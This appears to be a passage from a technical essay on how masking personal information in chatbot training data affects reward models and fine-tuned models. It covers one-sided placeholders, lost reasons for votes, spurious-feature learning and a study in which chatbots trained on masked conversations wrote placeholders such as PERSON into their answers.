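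The study sorts names by spelling, so it doesn't directly measure differences between ethnic groups. *Behind the Mask* (2022) compares how often detectors miss names associated with different races, ethnicities and genders. A name doesn't establish a person's background, but if a detector often misses a name used mostly by one group, members of that group face a greater privacy risk. Pham and colleagues cite earlier evidence of noticeable demographic bias in many open-source and commercial detectors that don't use large language models. OpenAI acknowledges that Privacy Filter may miss names that are uncommon or follow regional conventions, but its warning doesn't include a miss rate for each group.

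### When a detector masks only one answer

A name that a detector misses is a privacy problem in any dataset. If the detector masks the name in one answer of a preference pair but misses it in the other, it also creates a difference between the answers that wasn't there when the user voted. This one-sided masking leaves a placeholder in only one answer, and a reward model could learn to associate the placeholder with winning or losing.

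Suppose both answers name the same city once. The detector finds each mention with a probability of 0.62, its recall for locations when type is ignored. If its errors are independent, it masks the city in both answers in about 38 percent of pairs (0.62 × 0.62) and in neither answer in about 14 percent (0.38 × 0.38). In the remaining pairs, about 47 percent, only one answer contains a placeholder.

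The true share is almost certainly lower, because the errors aren't independent. Both answers contain the same string, and a detector that recognizes "Chicago" in one will usually recognize it in the other. If it mistakes an unfamiliar town for a surname once, it will probably do so again. Both answers also respond to the same prompt, so the city often appears in similar sentences. If $p$ is the recall and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes, the share of one-sided pairs is

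$$2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

| Correlation | Both masked | One masked | Neither masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 47% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 5% | 36% |

The correlation for real preference pairs is unknown. Pham and colleagues use a related measure, consistency, which is highest when a model classifies a name the same way in five different passages. The recall of 0.62 is also only a rough guide, because it combines cities with street addresses and other locations.

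Even when a detector masks both mentions, it may give them different typed placeholders. Recall for locations is 0.53 when the type must be correct, so if the detector's errors in the two answers are independent, both answers would have a correct LOCATION placeholder in 28 percent of pairs. In another 10 percent, the detector would mask both mentions but mislabel at least one, and one answer might appear to name a person where the other names a place.

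False alarms may cause more one-sided masking than missed cities do. If answer A recommends 400 mg of ibuprofen and answer B suggests asking a pharmacist, a detector that mistakes doses for dates can put a placeholder only in A. Detectors tend to repeat the same error on the same string, but that can't balance the masking here because B contains no dose.

A developer could prevent one-sided masking of identical strings by masking every copy of any string the detector finds in the prompt or either answer. If the city appears once in each of the three texts, the detector has three chances to catch it, and with a recall of 0.62 and independent errors it would succeed about 95 percent of the time. Correlated errors would lower that figure, but the city would still be masked in both answers or in neither. A false alarm would also mask every copy of a string, and the method would not link "New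 York" in one answer to "NYC" in the other.

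## How masking changes a comparison and what a reward model can learn from it

Masking can erase the differences between two answers, hide the difference that decided the vote, or add a new one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the effect on the scores, which is simple to work out by hand. The size of the effect in practice is less certain, because the evidence comes from studies of wrong labels and of other surface features, such as bold type.

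### When the answers become identical

Suppose Daniel's answer B had also given his phone number, so that the swapped names were the only difference. With typed placeholders, both answers would read, "Dear Dr. NAME, could we move my appointment on DATE to the following week? My number is PHONE. NAME." A reward model gives identical texts the same score, so the score difference is zero, the formula gives A a 50 percent chance of winning, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.693.

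The model can't learn from this penalty, even though it is substantial. When the two texts are the same, any change to the model shifts both scores equally, so the penalty stays at ln 2 however long training lasts. DPO has the same problem because the chatbot assigns the same probability to both copies. The pair has in effect been dropped, although processing it still takes compute.

Identical pairs also distort test scores. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, the benchmark RewardBench counts a prediction as correct only if the chosen answer scores higher, so a tie is an error. If masking made the two answers identical in 4 percent of the pairs in such a test set, no reward model could score above 96 percent.

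Two chatbots rarely write the same email word for word, so exact matches are probably uncommon in votes from public comparison sites. They would be more common where someone made the worse answer by editing the better one. The benchmark RM-Bench has pairs where changing a word or so introduces a factual error. If the wrong word is a date or a name, masking removes the error.

Reward models already train on many pairs with little contrast. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of votes on helpfulness and harmlessness. By those labels, neither answer was better in 73 percent of pairs. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared training on pairs with dissimilar answers against training on a random sample of the same size. Dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million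 parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. A developer can probably lose some pairs without much harm, but the pairs lost to masking are those that would have taught the model to check names, dates and numbers.

### When masking hides the reason for the vote

In Daniel's actual pair, the one difference left after typed masking is that only answer A has the sentence about a phone number. Training therefore attributes Daniel's vote to that sentence, although he voted because of the names.

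Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects a vote but doesn't reach the reward model. They prove that a standard reward model, given unlimited data and randomly chosen comparisons, ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives, regardless of how much better or worse it is.

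For example, suppose many users ask for an email to their doctor. One common answer begins "Dear Dr. NAME" after masking. The original had the right name in 70 percent of cases and the wrong one in 30 percent. The alternative begins "Dear Doctor". Users always prefer the right name to no name, and no name to the wrong one. The masked answer therefore wins 70 percent of its comparisons, and the reward model scores it ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above the alternative. But a user gains little from seeing the right name and may lose a lot by writing to the wrong person. If the right name is worth 1 point relative to "Dear Doctor" and the wrong name is worth −10, the masked answer is worth −2.3 points on average, so "Dear Doctor" is the better choice. A reward model with access to the names could reward only the right one.

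Differences that survive masking gain undeserved credit only if they are correlated with the hidden reason. Suppose 100 users each choose the email with the right names. If the longer email has the right names in 50 of the pairs, the labels look random after masking and length gains nothing. If the longer email has them in 70, perhaps because one chatbot both writes more and makes fewer mistakes, the model learns that being longer is worth 0.85. With the original text, the model could have attributed all 100 choices to the names. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes the same kind of mistake in reward models for reinforcement-learning agents, and lists irrelevant features, noisy preferences and causes the model can't observe among the contributing factors.

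Masking can also create contradictions. Suppose another user prefers a correct email without a phone number to one with swapped names and a phone number. After masking, this pair is identical to Daniel's but has the opposite label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious correlations, such as those with the format of the text. The paper leaves this out of its main results because the team hadn't studied it enough.

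Personal details often affect which answer is better. In *CAPID* (2026), GPT-4 answered questions with all detected PII masked, and again with only the less relevant PII masked. Two language-model judges read the original question and preferred the answers from the lighter masking in 73 to 80 percent of cases. But *CAPID* masked the questions before GPT-4 answered them, so the result doesn't show what share of real votes depend on a detail that a detector would later remove.

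### How much the lost reasons matter

If nothing left in a masked pair predicts the vote, the label is effectively random. A random label is wrong half the time, so hiding the reason for the vote in 20 percent of pairs should do about as much harm as reversing 10 percent of the labels at random. Researchers have tested the effect of reversing labels.

Shen and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the labels in four preference datasets. Their reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy, and at least 92 percent on votes from Chatbot Arena. The models' estimated probabilities moved closer to 50 percent, but they still mostly ranked the answers correctly.

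A reward model can get much worse with little loss of accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF and measured the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. Reversing 10 percent of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing 16 percent halved the gap in a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 33 percent halved it in one with 2 billion. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. Wu then used each model trained on reversed labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, though the scores from the model that chose them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

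These thresholds are high compared with the likely amount of masking. To halve the gap, masking would have to hide the reason in about a third of all pairs for Wu's smaller model and about two-thirds for the larger one. The French site's filter finds personal information in about 5 percent of conversations. Even if its maintainers masked those conversations and every vote in them depended on a masked detail, the effect would be like reversing 2.5 percent of the labels. The effect could be much larger for particular tasks. Mireshghallah and colleagues detected names in 46 percent of the emails and other communications in WildChat, so the same worst case for that task would be like reversing 23 percent of the labels.

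The harm from bad labels also depends on which pairs have them. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the model's signal, while reversing them on the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Masking probably produces many pairs with small gaps, but their labels would be random rather than consistently wrong, so the harm should be milder than in Wu's test.

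A site could try to preserve the reason for a preference by asking people to explain their choice. If the record noted that Daniel cared about the names, the reward model could use that note without seeing the names. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports early signs that such written criteria help models avoid spurious correlations. But people's explanations aren't very reliable. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers and justify their choices, and on 200 occasions secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed the switch 9 percent of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

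### When only one answer has a placeholder

One-sided masking can happen when the software misses a detail in one answer, as in up to 47 percent of pairs in the earlier example, where both answers name the same city. It also happens when only one answer contains a personal detail, as with Daniel's phone number. The better the placeholder predicts the vote, the more a reward model learns from it.

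Take all the pairs in which exactly one answer has a placeholder, and let $p$ be the share in which that answer won. Assume that nothing else differs systematically between the two sides. The model can then improve its predictions only by giving the placeholder a fixed score, $s$. The average penalty for these pairs is

$$L(s) = -p \ln \sigma(s) - (1-p) \ln \sigma(-s)$$

The first term covers the pairs that the placeholder answer won and the second those it lost. The slope of this curve is $\sigma(s) - p$, so the penalty is lowest when $\sigma(s) = p$, which gives

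$$s = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The score is zero if placeholder answers win half the time, and ln 1.5, or 0.405, if they win 60 percent of the time.

A bonus of 0.405 seems harmless, since it only raises the predicted chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, in line with the votes. Reinforcement learning can make much more of it. How much more depends on $\beta$, also called the KL coefficient, which sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its starting version. In the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues use, the trained chatbot's probability for an answer is proportional to

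$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding $s$ to the score of every answer with a placeholder therefore multiplies the odds of such an answer by

$$e^{s/\beta} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the chatbot originally wrote placeholders in 1 percent of its answers, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 58 to 99, and the share rises to 37 percent. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

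| Share of votes won by the placeholder answer | Learned score | Answers with placeholders, β = 0.5 | Answers with placeholders, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.2% | 37% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 5.2% | 98% |

A coefficient of 0.1 is realistic. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used it for DPO and started at 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. At 0.01, the formula gives placeholders in practically every answer if they win 60 percent of the votes. Real training probably stops well short of this exact solution, so the result is a poor forecast. DPO fits the same votes, so its exact solution contains the same factor.

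### What would weaken the effect

The calculation assumes that the reward model gives the placeholder the same score wherever it appears. A capable reward model might instead credit A specifically for including Daniel's phone number in the email, as he requested. The chatbot would then learn to include phone numbers when users ask for them.

Real reward models also don't fit votes exactly. The one Revel and colleagues studied ranked 26 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs against the human label, even though it had been trained on that dataset. Developers commonly train for a single pass over the data, which may end before the placeholder reaches its full score. The chatbot also has to write placeholders already for training to make them more common. If one in a million of its answers contains a placeholder, multiplying that rate by 58 gives 58 in a million.

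The number of one-sided pairs, where only one answer contains a placeholder, doesn't matter in the formula, because a placeholder in both answers or in neither cancels out. In practice, a model trained on few such pairs may not learn the feature, or may learn a preference that exists only by chance. When voters are indifferent to placeholders, 100 one-sided pairs still give a typical error of about 0.2 in the learned score, which changes the odds by a factor of 7 at $\beta = 0.1$. With 10,000 pairs, the typical error is 0.02 and the factor is 1.2.

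*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) offers some evidence that models ignore weak cues. Agents in its experiments trained on tasks where a superficial cue in the prompt correlated with using a tool. They learned to follow the cue when the correlation was 80 percent or more, and mostly didn't when it was 70 percent or less. A similar threshold in reward models would make a 60 percent share of votes harmless. But choosing a tool differs from scoring an answer, and the paper doesn't establish whether the threshold holds elsewhere.

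### Which way the votes might lean

Nobody appears to have published a value of $p$ for placeholders, although anyone with a masked preference dataset could calculate it. It could plausibly be above or below 50 percent.

If redaction comes after the vote, a placeholder replaces a specific detail that the voter saw. People who ask for an email with their phone number in it probably prefer the answer that includes the number, which would raise $p$. In safety data, $p$ could be lower instead. If one answer refuses to give a stranger's address and the other supplies it, masking puts ADDRESS in the answer that probably lost. Revel and colleagues measured feature imprint, an estimate of how many points a reward model adds or subtracts for a feature when other features stay the same. Training on HH-RLHF changed the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The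 trained model also rewarded text that protects privacy and penalized text that breaches it.

Voters who judge masked text can react to the placeholder itself. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) compared the answers a small model gave to original prompts with those it gave to prompts containing placeholders. The judges were also small language models, and they preferred the answers to the original prompts 75 to 80 percent of the time. This is only weak evidence that $p$ would fall below 50 percent, because the samples had at most 50 prompts and an answer to a masked prompt doesn't necessarily contain a placeholder.

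A reward model may also learn to favor placeholders for reasons unrelated to personal information. Suppose one chatbot writes better letters and also ends each one with a full block of contact details. After masking, its letters would contain more placeholders and win more votes, so the reward model could learn to associate placeholders with winning.

### What reward models learn from other surface features

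*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports the equivalent of $p$ for two features in 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer used list formatting, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time; for jargon, the share was 54.4 percent. The formula would turn these shares into scores of 0.64 and 0.18.

The researchers then rewrote answers so that two versions differed mainly in one feature. The models they tested preferred the list version 89.5 percent of the time. This is higher than 65.5 percent, but it doesn't prove that the models exaggerated the lean in their training data, because a bonus of any size decides the ranking when two answers are otherwise equal. The jargon result is better evidence of overreliance, because reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of those pairs. Across five features, the average correlation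 on the test pairs was −0.12 with human preferences and 0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences. The jargon result also suggests that a lean of only 54 percent may be enough, which is below the threshold in the tool-use experiments. However, the study doesn't rule out that the models already preferred jargon before they were trained on any votes.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased their training data toward formatted answers, so their experiment gives stronger evidence of cause. They removed every pair with bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer always labeled as better. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs per format, again with answers that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would choose the formatted answer about half the time.

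| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold answer preferred | List answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70 percent of it is at most about 500 pairs. Chatbots trained with the biased reward models used more bold type and lists. The increase was larger with PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, which score the chatbot's new answers during training, than with a single round of DPO.

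The experiment's result doesn't carry over directly to placeholders, because the formatted answer won every added pair. At the start of training, each one-sided pair pushes the feature's score up in proportion to $p - 0.5$, where $p$ is the share of such pairs that the feature wins. That difference is 0.5 when the feature always wins and 0.1 when it wins 60 percent of the time, so matching the initial push of 500 unanimous pairs would take about 2,500 one-sided pairs at 60 percent. That would be 3.5 percent of a dataset of 71,600 pairs, which is plausible for one with many letters and emails. Real pairs also differ in many ways besides the placeholder, which should slow the learning further.

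A fixed marker can affect a reward model's choice even when the answers differ in substance. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the right solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy fell from over 95 percent to as low as 73 percent. Placeholders are just as uniform, and *DynaCF* (2026) lists template-like expressions among the superficial features that reward models are known to favor.

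### What reward models memorize

A reward model can also learn features that come from how a dataset was made. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied two sets of human votes, PRISM (about 58,000 preference pairs) and Community Alignment (about 137,000). They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model separately on 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair included in 20 of the subsets.

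This let them measure counterfactual memorization, which is the average probability the model gives to the actual vote when it trained on the pair, minus the average when it didn't. If the averages are 90 and 60 percent, the score is 0.30. They then used 84 features of the answers, along with information about the users and chatbots, to predict which pairs the model would memorize. The predictions explained 39 percent of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33 percent in Community Alignment.

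In PRISM, which of the 21 chatbots wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors of memorization. The reward model never received the chatbots' names, so it must have recognized their styles. It favored some chatbots and had to memorize the pairs in which users rejected a favored chatbot's answer. In Community Alignment, the model memorized votes from the users with the least education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers suspect that the model was responding to that group's particular prompts and preferences.

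A placeholder is much easier to recognize than a chatbot's style, so a reward model of this size could almost certainly detect one. Whether the model would use placeholders to score answers depends on how well they predict the votes. The results for length suggest what might happen if it did. The model favored longer answers in new pairs and memorized the exceptions in its training data. A reward model that treated placeholders this way could do well on its training pairs and still misjudge new answers. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their results are associations, and the individual estimates are noisy because only five models were trained without each pair.

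### Reducing the lean

If every pair with a placeholder were dropped, the model would learn nothing about placeholders from the votes, but it might not be neutral toward them. Zhang and colleagues' reward model preferred bold type in 57.5 percent of tests after they had removed all the pairs containing it. This is weak evidence, because with 200 test pairs the result is only about two standard errors above 50 percent. The harm from dropping pairs was clearer in a related test, where deleting those with bold type or lists removed 57 percent of the data and lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench. The researchers got better results by training a second output to absorb the effect of formatting and then ignoring that output.

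Another option is to add pairs that contradict the lean. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on ties, pairs whose answers are equally good, to reduce reliance on spurious features. A developer can easily make ties for placeholders by filling one copy of an answer with surrogates and another with placeholders, then labeling the copies equal. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, adding as many ties as there are one-sided pairs moves $p$ from 60 to 55 percent and cuts the factor of 58 to about 7. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead labeled the answer with the unwanted feature as worse. In the simple formula, adding a fifth as many such pairs as there are one-sided pairs would cancel a 60 percent lean. In their experiments, the correction was only partial, with disagreement with human judges falling from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

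### The nearest test so far

No published study appears to train reward models on the same votes with and without redaction. *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest. The team used a language model to search 40 million preference pairs for PII. It flagged about 28,000, and most of the more sensitive cases contained indirect identifiers or fictional usernames. When the team removed the PII from test pairs or replaced it with neutral placeholders, their trained reward models still preferred the chosen answer in at least 99.46 percent of pairs.

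These results are good evidence that placeholders seldom reverse a ranking the model has already learned. They are only weak evidence of how models learn from masked text, because these models had trained on the originals. The test pairs also seem to come from the training data, which would help explain the near-perfect results, since the best model in the family agrees with human votes from Chatbot Arena only 79.8 percent of the time. Over 99 percent of the 40 million pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models, so the preferences probably seldom depended on a real person's details.

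The team concludes that its models don't rely on PII, but *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In its tests, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored the same answer higher when the prompt described the user as white or male. An effect like this largely cancels within a preference pair because both answers share a prompt, but it shows that personal details can change scores even when they don't change the ranking.

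### An experiment that would settle it

Developers could start with simpler checks. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference pairs for surface features that predict the label, and found that markdown headers predicted it among factual questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2. Running the same search on masked votes would show whether placeholders also predict the label. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question, and a similar test could compare NAME_1 with ordinary names. Revel and colleagues' method could add "contains a placeholder" to its features. None of these checks would isolate the effect of training on redacted votes.

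A full experiment needs preference pairs in which the researchers know where all the personal information is. They could insert invented details into existing pairs, as Furukawa and Oprea did for supervised fine-tuning, and add some pairs like Daniel's in which a wrong name decides the vote. They would then train the same reward model on several versions:

| Training data | What it would measure |
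|---|---|
| Original text | The baseline |
| Perfect masking of every inserted detail | The cost of hiding the reasons for votes |
| Masking with an ordinary detector | The added cost of missed details and false alarms |
| Ordinary detector, with every copy of a detected string masked | How much of that cost comes from inconsistent masking |
| Surrogates in place of every inserted detail | Whether the placeholder itself does harm |
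| Exclusion of pairs with personal details | The cost of losing whole conversations |
| Random removal of the same number of pairs | How much of that cost comes from having less data |

The main test would use new pairs in their original wording and report results separately for pairs where a name, date or number decided the vote. Overall accuracy could easily stay high even if the model failed on those pairs, so the researchers should also report score gaps and repeat each training run with several random seeds. To measure how a placeholder affects the score, they could score the same answer once with a placeholder and once with an ordinary name. They could then train a chatbot with each reward model, using the same KL coefficient, and count the placeholders in its answers.

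They should also vary $p$ by choosing which answers to mask so that the placeholder side wins 50, 55, 60, 70 or 80 percent of the votes. If the learned score rises along the curve $\ln(p/(1-p))$, even a slight imbalance in a masked dataset is a problem. If it stays near zero until about 80 percent, as in the tool-use experiments, most developers can ignore one-sided masking.

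## Whether chat models write placeholders into their answers

A reward model influences a chatbot only through its scores. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach placeholders more directly, because it trains the chatbot to reproduce answers, including any placeholders, token by token. When Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned a chatbot on masked medical conversations, it wrote placeholders in more than a third of the answers that called for personal details. They used no preference votes, but developers usually begin preference training with a chatbot that has already been through SFT, so any habit it picked up there would carry over.

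### How copying teaches the habit

SFT penalizes the chatbot for giving a low probability to the tokens of the target answer. If $x$ is the prompt plus any earlier conversation and $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$, the penalty is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token. The sum covers only the answer. The user's words influence the predictions but carry no penalty of their own.

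Suppose Daniel's masked email becomes a training example. The target begins "Dear Dr. PERSON," so training makes PERSON more likely after "Dear Dr." If 90 percent of the targets have PERSON there, and nothing in the prompt shows which ones, the penalty is lowest when the chatbot gives PERSON a 90 percent probability.

The chatbot could also learn something harmless from the same example. If the prompt says "my doctor, PERSON" and the answer says "Dear Dr. PERSON," one rule that fits is to copy whatever the prompt has in that place. A chatbot that learned this rule would still write "Dear Dr. Marsh" for a user who typed the real name. Another rule that fits is to write PERSON wherever a name belongs. Consistently masked examples can't favor one rule over the other, but inconsistent ones can:

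| Name in the prompt | Name in the answer | What the example teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Copy the name |
| Masked | Masked | Copy the placeholder, or write PERSON for every name |
| Real | Masked | Replace a real name with PERSON |
| Masked | Real | Supply a name that isn't in the prompt |

A real name in the prompt and a placeholder in the answer is the most harmful combination for a user like Daniel, and it may be common for some kinds of information. If a detector catches 62 percent of locations and its errors are independent, it will miss the city in the prompt but replace it in the answer in 24 percent of examples that mention a city once in each. Correlated errors would lower this figure, as with pairs of answers.

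Models can learn to make this replacement, since Garza and colleagues deliberately trained them to do it. In their training examples, the user gives the instruction "Mask the PII in the following text" with a passage, and the target output contains typed placeholders. Masked chat data contain the same kind of target without the instruction, so a chatbot trained on them has no signal that placeholders belong only in redaction tasks.

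### The direct test

Furukawa and Oprea trained some models on original conversations and others on masked ones, using the same settings and the same split between training and validation data. Their main model was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and they kept the version trained for five passes through the data.

They then compared the models on three common measures and one of their own, the placeholder-free response rate. This is the share of answers without a leftover placeholder, counting only turns where the task involves personal information.

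| Training text | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Placeholder-free response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, original | 2.37 | 25.3 | 0.720 | 100% |
| Medical, masked | 2.47 | 24.9 | 0.716 | 64.3% |
| Legal, original | 2.25 | 27.9 | 0.746 | 100% |
| Legal, masked | 2.37 | 25.9 | 0.735 | 84.8% |

An answer fails if it contains even one placeholder, so the chatbot may have handled most individual details properly. If every answer had five details and each turned into a placeholder independently, a failure rate of 8.5 percent per detail would produce the medical result, and 3.2 percent would produce the legal one. A user would still have to fix an email with one PERSON in it before sending it.

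The researchers don't explain why the medical model did so much worse. Presidio's measured accuracy was the same on both datasets, so that is probably not the reason. The mix of tasks might be the reason, because the medical conversations include requests for nearby hospitals and for nearby pharmacies, while the only similar legal task is finding a law firm. An answer that lists three clinics with their addresses has many places where a placeholder could appear.

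Some placeholders also had the wrong type: clinics and law firms again appeared as PERSON or DATE_TIME. A reader can guess what belongs in "Dear Dr. PERSON," but a recommendation to visit "PERSON, located at DATE_TIME" is useless. It is also hard to repair automatically, because software that looked up a person's name would insert that instead of the name of the clinic or firm.

The 36 percent figure in the medical result doesn't establish how often the chatbot ignored details it was given, because some of those details may never have been in the conversation. Furukawa and Oprea describe the details as provided, and for some tasks they are, as when the user pastes in a draft email or the prompt includes a list of nearby clinics. But in their sample conversation, the user names the doctor and asks for an email that mentions a birth date, phone number and email address, without stating any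 of the three. The target answer contains them because the researchers took them from the invented user's profile. The researchers assume a chatbot that remembers its users, but the sample doesn't show such a memory. A chatbot without access to the user's details has to leave a gap, invent a value or recall one from its training data, and a placeholder is arguably better than a stranger's phone number.

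For the same reason, the 100 percent score of the models trained on original text doesn't show that the details in their answers were correct. The measure checks only for placeholders. Answer B in Daniel's pair, which greets the patient and signs as the doctor, would pass, as would an email with a made-up birth date. A more informative test would count correct details, wrong details, omissions and placeholders separately, and would separate tasks where the prompt includes the details from tasks where it doesn't. It would also cover repeated training runs, since the published table has one result per model and no margin of error.

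Even so, the comparison is strong evidence that masking caused the placeholders. The two models differed only in whether their training text was masked, and the one trained on original text wrote no placeholders in the answers checked.

### Why the usual measures barely moved

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a reference answer. It is $e$ raised to the average penalty per token, so a few bad predictions in a long answer hardly affect it. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 2.37 on a 300-token answer. If the probability the model gives to the first token of the doctor's name falls from 99 percent to 1 percent, the perplexity rises only to 2.41. Fewer than three such failures per answer would account for the whole rise to 2.47 in the medical test.

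Perplexity can miss the problem even more completely. Suppose a model gives PERSON a probability of 51 percent and the right name 49 percent. If it always writes the most likely token, it will write PERSON every time, yet its perplexity will be less than 0.01 higher than that of a model that gives the name 99 percent. Perplexity is also measured without having the model write anything. At each step the evaluator supplies the correct text so far, so a model that would have written "Dear Dr. PERSON" continues from "Dear Dr. Marsh."

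These examples assume that the reference answers contain the real details. Furukawa and Oprea don't say whether they masked the references for the model trained on masked text. If they did, that model would get a better perplexity score for predicting PERSON.

BLEU counts how many runs of one to four words an answer shares with the reference. If a 200-word answer matches its reference exactly except that PERSON replaces one name in the middle, it scores 98.7 instead of 100. Real answers score much lower, at 25 to 28 in this test, because there are many good ways to word an email. One placeholder is therefore hard to detect among the many harmless differences. Cosine similarity, as used here, compares numerical summaries of the two texts' meanings. Addressing an email about an appendectomy to Dr. PERSON would probably change this score little, because the email is still about the same subject.

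The three standard measures understated the problem and ranked the two datasets in the wrong order. All three changed more on the legal data than on the medical data, but the share of answers containing placeholders was more than twice as high on the medical data. A developer who used perplexity to decide which model to check first would have started with the legal one.

### Earlier models trained on redacted text

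Researchers noticed a related problem in hospital notes before chatbots were common. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, trained versions of BERT on about two million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. BERT is a language model that researchers mainly use to classify and label text, not to write it. In the notes, standardized tags replace names, dates and other identifiers.

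The extra training improved plain BERT by about three points on each of three medical language tasks. On two tests of finding personal information, where the text contained realistic invented names instead of tags, its scores fell from 93.9 to 91.5 and from 92.8 to 92.6. BioBERT, a version already trained on biomedical papers, fell from 94.8 to 94.7 and from 93.0 to 92.5 on those tests with the same extra training.

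They hypothesize that the model had grown used to sentences in which a tag always marks the identifier, and the tests had no such sentences. Apart from the 2.4-point drop, the differences are small enough to be noise. They suggested putting invented names into the notes before training but didn't try it. *Hurtful Words* (2020), a later study that trained its own clinical BERT, criticizes existing models for either leaving the tags in or removing them. These findings are an early case of redacted training text leaving a model less prepared for ordinary names, but they don't show a model writing placeholders.

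Several code models have trained on placeholders. For *StarCoder* (2023), the BigCode project replaced names, email addresses, keys and passwords in source code with `<NAME>`, `<EMAIL>`, `<KEY>` and `<PASSWORD>`. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) kept this method, and *Granite Code Models* (2024) adopted it for a separate family of models.

Many of the placeholders in StarCoder's training data probably protect nobody. Of the 5,900 names that BigCode's annotators marked, 53 percent were in license headers, where authors usually give their names voluntarily so that others will credit them. BigCode considered leaving these names in, but its detector couldn't distinguish them well enough, so the final version treats all names alike. Copyright notices are highly repetitive, and a model trained on many that end in NAME could easily produce another, so license headers are a good place to look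 for placeholders in its output. The redaction methods show only that the models could have learned to write NAME in new code, not whether they do so.

BigCode handled usernames and IP addresses differently. In discussions among programmers, it put labels such as username_1 at the start of each comment so that the model could tell the speakers apart. A model that continues such a discussion is supposed to write these labels. BigCode replaced each IP address with one picked at random from five invented addresses of the same type. A model could learn to overuse those five, and a search for placeholders would not find them.

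Documented cases of a chatbot writing NAME_1 are harder to find. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains that placeholder, and Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned models on a selection of its conversations. Those models could have learned to write NAME_1, but the number of placeholders in a dataset can't establish whether they did.

### What probably governs how often it happens

Furukawa and Oprea compared fully masked data with unmasked data but didn't test partially masked data, so what follows is mostly reasoning from how SFT works, with some indirect evidence.

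Placeholders in answers should matter far more than placeholders in prompts, because SFT trains the chatbot to reproduce only the answers. Placeholders in prompts have an indirect effect. Presidio caught 99 percent of the names in the test data, so the chatbot saw hardly any real names in prompts during fine-tuning. A prompt with a real name at test time was therefore unlike most of its fine-tuning data, and the chatbot could either copy the name, as it had learned to do before fine-tuning, or write PERSON, as it had learned to do during fine-tuning. The medical result looks like a mixture of the two. Training one model on masked prompts with original answers, and another on original prompts with masked answers, would measure each effect.

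Furukawa and Oprea added tasks involving personal details throughout their datasets, so placeholders were far more common than they would be in a general collection of chats. But the share within a given kind of answer probably matters more than the share overall, so a placeholder that is rare in the whole dataset may still do harm. Suppose emails make up 5 percent of a dataset and 90 percent of them have a masked greeting. Only 4.5 percent of all answers contain a placeholder, yet a chatbot that fits the data closely will learn to put one in nearly every email greeting. The number of examples also matters, since a handful may be too few to teach the habit.

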